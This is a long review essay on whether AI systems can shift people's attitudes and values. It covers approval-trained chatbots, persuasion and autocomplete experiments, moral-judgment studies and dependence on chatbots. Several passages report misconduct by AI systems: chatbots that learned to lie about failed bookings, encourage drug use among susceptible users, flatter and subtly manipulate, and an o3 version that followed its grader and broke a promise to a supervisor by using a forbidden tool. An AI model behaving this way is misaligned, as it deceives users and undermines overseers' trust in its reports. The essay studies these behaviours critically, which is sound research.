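Chatbots trained on approval have a similar problem, whose mildest form is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training can reward flattery without anyone intending it. Suppose a user states a mistaken opinion, and evaluators compare a reply that corrects her with one that agrees. Some evaluators can't tell which reply is right and some enjoy agreement, so the agreeable reply might win 60 of 100 comparisons.

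The model that learns from these comparisons usually scores replies so that the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one reply to the other. Here the odds are 60 to 40, so the agreeable reply scores about 0.4 higher. The gap is small, but training pushes the chatbot towards the higher score whenever the choice comes up, so a mild preference among evaluators can become a strong habit in the chatbot.

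Researchers have found sycophancy in many language models, with some evidence that approval training contributes to it. But models first learn from huge amounts of human writing, and in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) considered it unclear how much each stage contributes.

Their own experiments tested what happens when users, rather than paid evaluators, give the approval. A chatbot usually knows nothing about the evaluator judging its answer, so it can only learn what pleases evaluators on average. But it can pick up clues about a user during a conversation and adapt to her.

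Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot towards the approved conversations and away from the others, collected new conversations, and repeated the process. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour:

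- In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement.
- When a booking failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, because users gave poor ratings if it admitted the error.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
- On political questions, it agreed with users however extreme their views were.

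Most of this exploits people as they are. The third case comes closest to a full influence incentive, because the chatbot's advice changed what users did, which changed their later ratings. The researchers made the harmful choice turn out well for the simulated user in the short term, which they admit is unrealistic.

Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues ran the therapy conversations again with only 2% of users willing to do so. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character, even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. It encouraged them to use drugs and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour would barely affect an average over all users, and the trained chatbots often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

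The researchers' remedies worked only in part. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it taught the chatbot to manipulate users more subtly. Instead of lying about failed bookings, the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

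All these users were simulated, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. They do show that a model can learn through training to find a small susceptible group if one exists. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training for approval led models to mislead human evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct. This makes it less likely that the effect occurs only with simulated users.

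El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, later extended the idea from individual users to audiences. They trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience of 20 characters would prefer. The models became more persuasive, and harmful content increased in nine of ten cases. One model's share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, although the other's fell. In the one check with real people, participants preferred the trained model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. The experiment did not test whether the messages changed what the audience valued.

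### Learning to please the grader

So far the systems have learned whatever behaviour earned approval. A more capable model might also learn the criteria used by its grader, the process that scores its outputs during training, and aim to meet them directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They used four versions saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training.

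When users and the grader want the same thing, a model that serves its users behaves the same as one that serves its grader. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader. The researchers also ran versions in which the grader's preferences conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership.

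Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader than earlier versions did, against both users and leadership. When the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little during training.

The researchers then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

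This differs from sycophancy, since a model that follows its grader will go against the user when the two disagree. The study also did not involve changing anyone's mind. It is relevant to influence incentives because the grader may be a person, or a model trained to predict what people approve of. A system that aims at approval, rather than what approval was meant to measure, could also gain by changing what people approve of. Whether models would generalise that far is unknown. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

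### Are deployed systems too short-sighted?

Many deployed recommenders look much less threatening than these simulations. They rank posts by the user's predicted reaction, so they resemble the one-day optimiser, which chose varied posts. The ordinary learners in Krueger and colleagues' tests also mostly ignored future rewards when the researchers set them to. On this view, the software can't steer anyone, because it isn't rewarded for what a user does next month.

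Besides training their products with an algorithm, companies compare versions and keep the ones that do best, much as population-based training does. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed its chatbots for entertainment and companionship on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training scored one reply at a time, which is about as short-sighted as training can be. But Meta then tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days and measured how often and how much they used the chatbots. Seven of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch increased engagement, with rises of up to 8.8% in how often people used the chatbots and 19.4% in how much.

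One version did unusually well on the model that scored single replies, yet the people who used it engaged 2.9% less than before. The engineers put the week-long results ahead of the single-reply score, treated the version as a failure and changed how they trained later ones. In the ten-day example, a seven-day test would favour outrage by 4.55 points to 4.2, even if each version of the feed were optimised only one day ahead.

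This doesn't show that Meta's tests selected chatbots that changed people. Engagement also rose when the chatbots became able to generate images, and Nie and colleagues did not measure users' values. Eight releases provide much weaker selection than the repeated copying in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. A seven-day test also can't select for a change that takes months to increase engagement.

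Some recommenders do optimise for longer-term results. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning, which can do this. Researchers are also building better tools for such training. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated user, built from the records of 2.5 million people on a Chinese-language platform, that predicts how someone with a given history will react to the next item. A developer could use such a simulator to train a recommender over long sequences without experimenting on real people. If the simulated users changed in response to what they saw, the recommender could learn to exploit those changes too.

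A system can do harm without looking far ahead. The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to deceive and manipulate even when training covered only one or two turns of conversation. Training on up to ten turns did not make their behaviour much worse, although the researchers suspect their training method was too unstable to benefit from the extra length.

The objection therefore holds against the fear that deployed recommenders carry out long plans like the one that polarised the simulated left-wing user, since there is little evidence that they do. It is less reassuring in general, because a short-sighted system can change people by accident, and the company that runs it may then keep the change because engagement went up.

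Users can also resist a recommender's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know that a recommender may influence them and so consume less of what it offers. In the model, this can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in opinion while people still get some benefit from the platform. But people have to be aware of the influence, and most of the X users whose feeds Piccardi and colleagues reordered noticed no change.

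## How far can conversation with AI shift values?

Experiments with simulated users can show that a chatbot might learn to influence people, but real people have their own memories, friends and convictions, and may be harder to influence. The largest experiments with real people measured political attitudes. Others measured moral judgments about particular cases, or had people fill in Schwartz's values questionnaire before and after a chat. The evidence is strongest for attitudes and much weaker for values.

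### What makes AI persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

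Reading a 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 6.1 points. Talking with the model moved them 2.9 points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for their initial training. But later training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

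The researchers also deliberately made some models more persuasive. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the user's opinion most. This raised the average effect of two openly available models by 2.3 points, from 7.3. It added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively. The method is a deliberate influence incentive because a reply scores well only if it seems likely to change the user.

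In these experiments, giving the models personal information about each listener added only 0.4 points to their persuasive effect, though many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments in this way. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, and beat a simple instruction to be persuasive by 2.3 points. The facts did not have to be true to persuade, and the methods of training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

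*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes similar results from an experiment by Lin and colleagues on the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of this effect remained a month later. Support rose more among people who initially opposed the candidate than among existing supporters. Of 27 rhetorical strategies, supplying facts was again among the best predictors of success.

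According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in that experiment knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the influence was not covert. Vargiu and Nai point out that people outside an experiment can ignore a chatbot, and that they hear many competing messages. It is unclear how much of the effect would remain in those conditions.

### Why attitudes are only indirect evidence

An attitude can change while a person's values stay the same. Suppose a voter gives security a weight of 0.6 and freedom a weight of 0.4. She believes a proposed surveillance law would do 2 points of good for security and 3 points of harm to freedom. Her overall view of the law is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so she is undecided.

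If a chatbot convinces her that the law would do 4 points of good for security, her view rises to 1.2. It would also rise to 1.2 if she kept her beliefs but her weights moved to 0.84 for security and 0.16 for freedom. Researchers who survey only whether she supports the law can't tell whether her beliefs or her values changed.

The success of factual arguments in the political experiments suggests that much of the change in people's political views came from changes in belief. Someone who hears that a policy would shorten hospital waiting times can support it because of values she has always held. A short conversation can have effects that last for weeks, so it would be rash to assume that conversation can't change values. But the experiments did not measure how much weight people gave to values such as security or freedom, before or after.

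### Influence without a debate

AI can also change people's attitudes without arguing with them. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to praise social media for half of these people and to criticise it for the other half.

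In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations towards its view, and the critical one by 0.19 towards its own. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, so they hadn't simply accepted them to finish quickly. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose view the assistant shared disagreed that its suggestions were balanced, compared with 30% of those it contradicted.

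People's posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence. If the assistant had gradually convinced them with good arguments, the posts should have moved further towards its view as they went on. Jakesch and colleagues suggest people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published two follow-up experiments in 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. An assistant that favoured testing moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than a list of the same arguments did. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of its suggestions.

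In the 2023 experiment, researchers asked people about their earlier opinions only after they had used the assistant. The second follow-up avoided this problem by measuring the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not change. Telling people about the bias, either beforehand or straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Several of the original researchers took part, so an independent replication would still be useful. Both experiments measured only short-term effects.

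In all these experiments, someone had chosen the assistant's slant. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested what happens when nobody does. They had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia and others read ones by GPT-4o, which were also factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

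| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to take a liberal view | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to take a conservative view | 3.36 |

The default summaries had a small and rather fragile effect of 0.14 standard deviations. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analysed each group separately. A further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was no effect.

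The comparison also uses Wikipedia as the baseline, so if Wikipedia's own accounts are slanted, the default summaries may have corrected a slant rather than added one. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell says the effects are modest but could compound for someone who often asks chatbots for facts, though the experiment did not test whether they do.

### Moral judgments after five minutes of chat

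A moral judgment is closer to a value than an opinion about fracking is, because it directly applies a standard of right and wrong. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. For each scenario, they rated from 1 to 9 how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again.

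For four of the scenarios, the chatbot tried to change the participant's judgment of the case. It argued for leniency if she had rated the act above 5, for a stricter view if she had rated it below 5, and in a random direction if she had rated it exactly 5. It raised points such as foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences to make an act seem worse, and brought up the pressure the person was under or the chance to put things right to make it seem more excusable. It was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing. For the other four scenarios, a control chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

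Of the 53 participants, 47 rated the scenarios once more about two weeks later. Their average ratings of immorality were as follows:

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

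Both kinds of argument shifted ratings significantly in the intended direction, and the later ratings still differed significantly from the first ones. The control ratings did not change significantly. Teng and colleagues conclude that brief chats can cause lasting changes in people's core moral values without their noticing.

The results for punishment fit that conclusion less well. The chatbot's small overall effect on punishment ratings straight after the chat had disappeared two weeks later. People who heard the stricter arguments did want more punishment at the follow-up than at the start (4.25 compared with 3.23), but arguments for leniency had no significant effect at any point. The researchers note that they instructed the chatbot to target only the immorality ratings.

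This could explain why judgments of immorality changed more than judgments of punishment, but a change in values should affect more than judgments of a single case. Someone who had come to care more about fairness would presumably also judge other cases of favouritism more harshly. Participants did not rate any new scenarios, so we don't know whether this happened. The chatbot's arguments were also mostly about the case at hand. Someone who considers for the first time that a manager may have been under pressure can judge the promotion less harshly without changing their standards.

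### Persuasion or regression to the mean?

The ratings are harder to interpret because the chatbot always pushed people with extreme ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way without any persuasion, an effect known as regression to the mean. A rating reflects a person's settled view plus some chance, such as her mood or a hasty reading. Chance often helps make a rating extreme, and it is unlikely to have as strong an effect in the same direction next time.

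If ratings average 5.5 and people typically keep 80% of their original distance from that average after two weeks, ratings that began at 7.48 would fall to about 7.08 without any persuasion. That is more than half of the observed drop to 6.81. Ratings that began at 3.19 would rise to about 3.65, which is less than a third of the observed rise to 4.67. The 80% is invented, but the example shows why regression to the mean could explain more of the result for leniency than of the result for strictness.

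The average control rating can't rule this out. It combines high and low ratings, which regress in opposite directions, so their changes largely cancel out. The study's overall score for persuasion has the same weakness. If a participant drifted from 8 to 7 for no particular reason, she would score +0.125 in the persuasion condition, because her drift matched the chatbot's aim, but −0.125 in the control condition.

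To test whether regression to the mean could explain their results, Teng and colleagues ran a supplementary analysis. They split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it, and compared each group with the chatbot condition that started on the same side. Straight after the chat, ratings had moved significantly more in the chatbot conditions than in the matching controls. Regression therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect, although the evidence for leniency only just reached significance.

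The supplement gives weaker support to the claim that the effect lasts. Between the second and third ratings, the high control ratings fell significantly, which the researchers attribute to regression, while ratings in the leniency condition held steady. They take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But if only the control ratings fell, the gap between the groups must have narrowed. Measuring how much of the gap remained would require comparing the first and last ratings in both groups, a comparison the supplement does not report.

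The paper also describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but ratings did not change significantly in either chatbot condition between the end of the chat and the follow-up. It gives two figures for its largest follow-up effect, 2.069 standard deviations in the abstract and 2.269 in the results, so the points on the scale are a better guide.

Five minutes of thinking about almost any moral case may make it seem less clear-cut, which would also move ratings towards the middle. The control chats were about pets and other neutral topics, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of further thought. A chatbot that discussed the scenarios without taking sides would have been a better comparison.

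The evidence that participants were unaware of the influence is also indirect. They rated the two chatbots as similarly likeable and convincing, but someone can like a chatbot and find it convincing while knowing what it is trying to do. Asking participants whether they had noticed an attempt to change their minds would have been more informative.

### Value priorities after a neutral conversation

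Rahman and colleagues measured values more directly. They registered their plans in advance and randomly assigned 200 American adults to four groups of 50. Everyone read three real dilemmas from Reddit and wrote advice on each. In one, a man had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but his partner liked the city where they lived. In another, a man had signed a lease two hours away from his family, who relied on him for half the rent and for the care of a younger sibling with a learning disability. After writing each piece of advice, participants answered a different third of Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire.

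For the second dilemma only, three of the groups talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told each model to act as a thinking partner and help the participant reason without recommending anything, and they named no values in the instructions. The fourth group read a fixed text, compiled from the three models' output, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

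The main outcome was personal focus, the priority people give to values that serve their own interests over values that concern their relations with others. The score is the average priority on seven questionnaire items minus the average on ten others:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

For example, someone might have priorities of +0.2 for openness to change, −0.6 for self-enhancement, 0 for conservation and +0.5 for self-transcendence. Her score would be −0.39, slightly on the social side. Participants started at about that score on average.

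To estimate the conversation's effect, Rahman and colleagues subtracted the readers' change from the change in each chat group. Just after the second dilemma, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than among readers, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini. These effects, of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, are about as large as those in the experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed, most of which set out to change particular values.

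The third dilemma involved no AI and took participants about six minutes. After it, the chat groups' differences from the readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was significant. Personal focus had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the chat groups and risen by 0.11 among the readers, so roughly a third of the narrowing came from the readers. Both the chat groups and the readers were still somewhat more focused on personal values than at the start.

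The shift came mainly from self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. Its priority rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the readers. Participants' unadjusted ratings for self-transcendence, which includes concern for other people, barely changed after the chat. Its priority score fell largely because the score subtracts each person's average rating, and participants tended to rate the whole questionnaire a little higher after the chat.

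It is not clear what caused the shift. The groups that chatted spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma than the readers did, and their conversations could include considerations that the fixed text left out. The extra time or content, rather than conversation itself, might therefore explain the effect. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models have the individualistic leanings that earlier researchers found in their output, but they did not check whether the replies in these chats favoured ambition over family. Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose priorities would shift.

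We also don't know whether the shift affected the advice people gave. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but the researchers did not score which option each participant recommended. When the researchers mapped all the advice by similarity of meaning, the dilemma explained 81% of the variation and the participant's group explained 0.6%. This is weak evidence that the advice changed little, because a change in the recommended option might not show up on such a map.

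### Why one effect might last and the other fade

A five-minute chat appeared to change moral judgments for two weeks, while a chat of up to ten minutes appeared to change value priorities for only a few minutes. Regression to the mean may explain part of this contrast, because it could have produced some of the lasting effect. But even if Teng and colleagues are right that their effect lasted, both results could be true.

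In the Hong Kong study, participants rated the same scenarios three times, so someone who read about the manager again might recall an argument about him or her own previous answer. Rahman and colleagues gave their participants a new dilemma and new questionnaire items each time, so a shift could show up later only if it carried over to a new situation, as a change in someone's values should. This made their test stricter than the Hong Kong one, even though the delay was far shorter.

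The conversations also differed. Rahman and colleagues attribute the fading to accessibility, the ease with which an idea comes to mind. Recently used ideas influence the next judgment, but this effect fades with time. Talking about a job offer might make ambition more prominent until the next dilemma brings up something else. The chatbot in Hong Kong gave people reasons for a particular conclusion, which they can remember and apply when the same case comes up again.

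Bardi and Goodwin's model of value change likewise distinguishes passing cues from conscious reconsideration. The political experiments fit this explanation too, because they relied on arguments and roughly a third or more of their effect remained after a month. Rahman and colleagues also cite research in which longer conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But all these lasting changes were in beliefs, attitudes or judgments about particular cases, rather than in how much weight people gave to their values.

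Teng and colleagues offer a different explanation, that persuasion by AI may last longer than influence by other people. They cite an experiment in which conformity to other people's opinions lasted no more than three days. But learning what other people think is different from discussing the reasons for five minutes. To compare AI with people, Teng and colleagues would have needed a human to hold the same conversations in place of the AI.

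If accessibility is the right explanation, one neutral conversation probably changes a person's lasting values very little. It could still affect her life if she makes a decision before the shift fades. For example, she might accept a job offer the evening she discusses it with a chatbot, then live with that choice for years after her priorities have returned to normal. If she discusses every such decision with a chatbot, the same shift might recur each time. Neither experiment followed people through repeated conversations of this kind, so neither can show how they would affect her values.

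## How does dependence give a system power over values?

A single neutral chat shifted people's value priorities for only a few minutes, but many people go back to the same chatbot every day. Some come to depend on it, which gives the chatbot and its owner a power over them that a one-off conversation does not, because it is harder to give up something that has become part of daily life than to close a persuasive message.

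### Reliance, attachment, deference and coercion

Suppose a woman starts using a chatbot to draft her work emails. This is useful reliance, because it saves her time and she could still write the emails herself. After a few months she also talks to it most evenings and misses it when the service is down, so she has formed an emotional attachment. When she quarrels with her sister, she asks the chatbot who was right and treats its answer as final. This is deference to authority, accepting a judgment because of its source, without weighing the reasons for it.

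Dependence on a system is coerced when a person can't leave without serious loss, and the system or its owner created or exploits that loss. People with pacemakers would suffer badly without them, but their dependence isn't coerced unless somebody takes advantage of it. If the chatbot's owner stopped the woman from taking her years of conversations elsewhere and then doubled the price, her dependence would be coerced.

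A person can have one kind of dependence without the others. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) draws on attachment theory, which holds that people become attached to partners who seem safe and reliable. Chatbots can seem both, since they are available at all hours and users needn't worry about annoying them. But someone can feel this attachment and still ignore the chatbot's advice. Researchers also measure different kinds separately. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which participants filled in one questionnaire on emotional dependence and another on problematic use.

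### How reliance could become power

Dependence begins when a system takes over something a person used to do herself or get from other people. Her alternatives then weaken because she confides in her friends less and gets out of practice at deciding alone, which makes the system harder to leave. Eventually she accepts its judgments because she has little to check them against, or she adapts her values so that she can keep using it.

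An invented example shows how this gives the owner power. Suppose the chatbot is worth 10 points a month to the woman, and her best alternative, talking to friends, is worth 8. If the owner made the chatbot more than 2 points worse for her, perhaps by having it promote products, she would leave. A year later she has lost touch with some of those friends, so the alternative is worth only 5. She would also lose a companion that remembers her life if she left, which would make her another 3 points a month worse off. The owner can now make the chatbot up to 8 points worse before she leaves, even though it is no better than it was. The owner could use that margin to make money, or to steer her values in ways that would once have made her leave.

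There is good evidence that people hand judgments over to chatbots. The evidence that their alternatives to chatbots weaken is mixed, and the evidence on how hard it is to stop using them is mostly indirect. It is still conjecture that people lastingly lose judgment or adapt their values to keep access.

### Handing over judgment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this behaviour. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The study defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less authentic or their actions less consistent with their values.

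Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the land is only degraded scrub. It could leave her factual beliefs alone but pressure her into thinking economic needs should override nature. Or it could draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

Because transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, the researchers mainly rated the potential for each kind of distortion:

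- Reality distortion potential arises when a chatbot could lead someone to false beliefs. In severe cases, it confirms delusions or invents information.
- Value-judgment distortion potential arises when someone hands moral judgments to the chatbot, for example by asking it to say whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion potential arises when someone hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to write to a partner.

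They also rated four amplifying factors, which they expected to make disempowerment more likely. Authority projection means treating the chatbot as a superior judge. Attachment means having a strong emotional bond with it. Reliance and dependency means needing it to function in daily life. Vulnerability covers crises, isolation and other distressing circumstances.

The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on each scale as none, mild, moderate or severe. When it rated the potential for distortion moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as regret. Finally, it summarised the behaviour, and software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private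 chats.

On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a severe conversation that the model rated moderate would count as a match. The filter also lost slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that humans would have kept.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two distortions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

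The risk was highest in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with about 5% on healthcare and under 1% on software development. In many of the flagged relationship chats, users asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, and the users rarely pushed back. Other users had Claude write series of romantic messages, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

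All four amplifying factors were associated with higher rates of both potential and actual distortion. Authority projection and attachment were most strongly linked to actual distortion. These are correlations, so they don't show that attachment caused anyone to lose their judgment. Being in trouble may lead people both to become attached to a chatbot and to ask it to decide for them.

The classifier found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users sent messages drafted by Claude, then said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no actual value-judgment distortion in the sample.

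The researchers could easily miss this harm in transcripts, because their method relied on users recognising it and saying so in the same conversation. A user may regret a judgment years later, or never tell the chatbot. The researchers also couldn't follow a person from one conversation to the next. Someone whose values had changed might feel no regret, because she would be judging by her new values.

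Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and to those in which they had actually adopted false beliefs. In this separate data, the classifier did flag cases of actual value-judgment distortion. Users rated these and cases of actual action distortion well below average, probably because they often expressed regret in them.

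This creates a risk if developers train on such ratings, since training a model for approval can teach it to flatter. But when the researchers tested one of the models Anthropic uses to predict approval, it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies. The share of flagged conversations also rose over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected a change in Claude, in its users, or only in the kind of user who leaves ratings.

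The study did not compare these conversations with ones between people. A woman who tells a friend about a bad boyfriend may also hear that he is toxic and that she should leave. The figures therefore show that people hand such judgments to Claude, but not that Claude distorts them more than a friend would.

### Flattery brings people back

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

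The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute like those on the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, according to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025).

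People who talked with the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked with the disapproving one. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour. They trusted the chatbot more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The effects on judgment were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants wrote a message to the other person. In that message, 50% of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

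In one of the experiments, the researchers also tested the effect of authority by telling some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants who were told it was an AI trusted the adviser less, but the reply influenced their judgment about as much. Approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, whether they believed it was a human or an AI.

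The "dependence" in the paper's title means only that participants said, after one session, that they intended to return. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so.

### Do people turn away from each other?

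A longer trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with both problems. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. To make the neutral version, the researchers had a second model remove approving language from GPT-4o's replies.

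People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the flattering chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70). Both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers attribute part of the lower satisfaction to participants comparing the flattering chatbot with the people in their lives, since it made them feel almost as well understood.

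The flattering chatbot had no significant effect on how much time participants spent with others, how well understood they felt by other people, or their intellectual humility. They found the alternatives to the chatbot a little less appealing, but had not withdrawn from them. Three weeks is too short to show whether the effect would grow. The advice itself may also affect values, since the flattering chatbot gave advice that was more self-focused and less concerned with other people than the other versions did.

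One trial of a companion app found little effect on its users. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either chatted with Replika, a popular companion app, or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health, or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users who saw the chatbot as more human reported a greater, mostly positive effect on their relationships.

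This trial compared companion use with no AI, which is a better baseline for judging whether companion use harms people. But only 155 people completed it, so it would probably have missed effects as small as those Ibrahim and colleagues found. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than the companion at a follow-up four weeks later. That counts against the idea that companion apps are habit-forming for everyone who tries them. However, people paid to use an app may react differently from those who seek one out.

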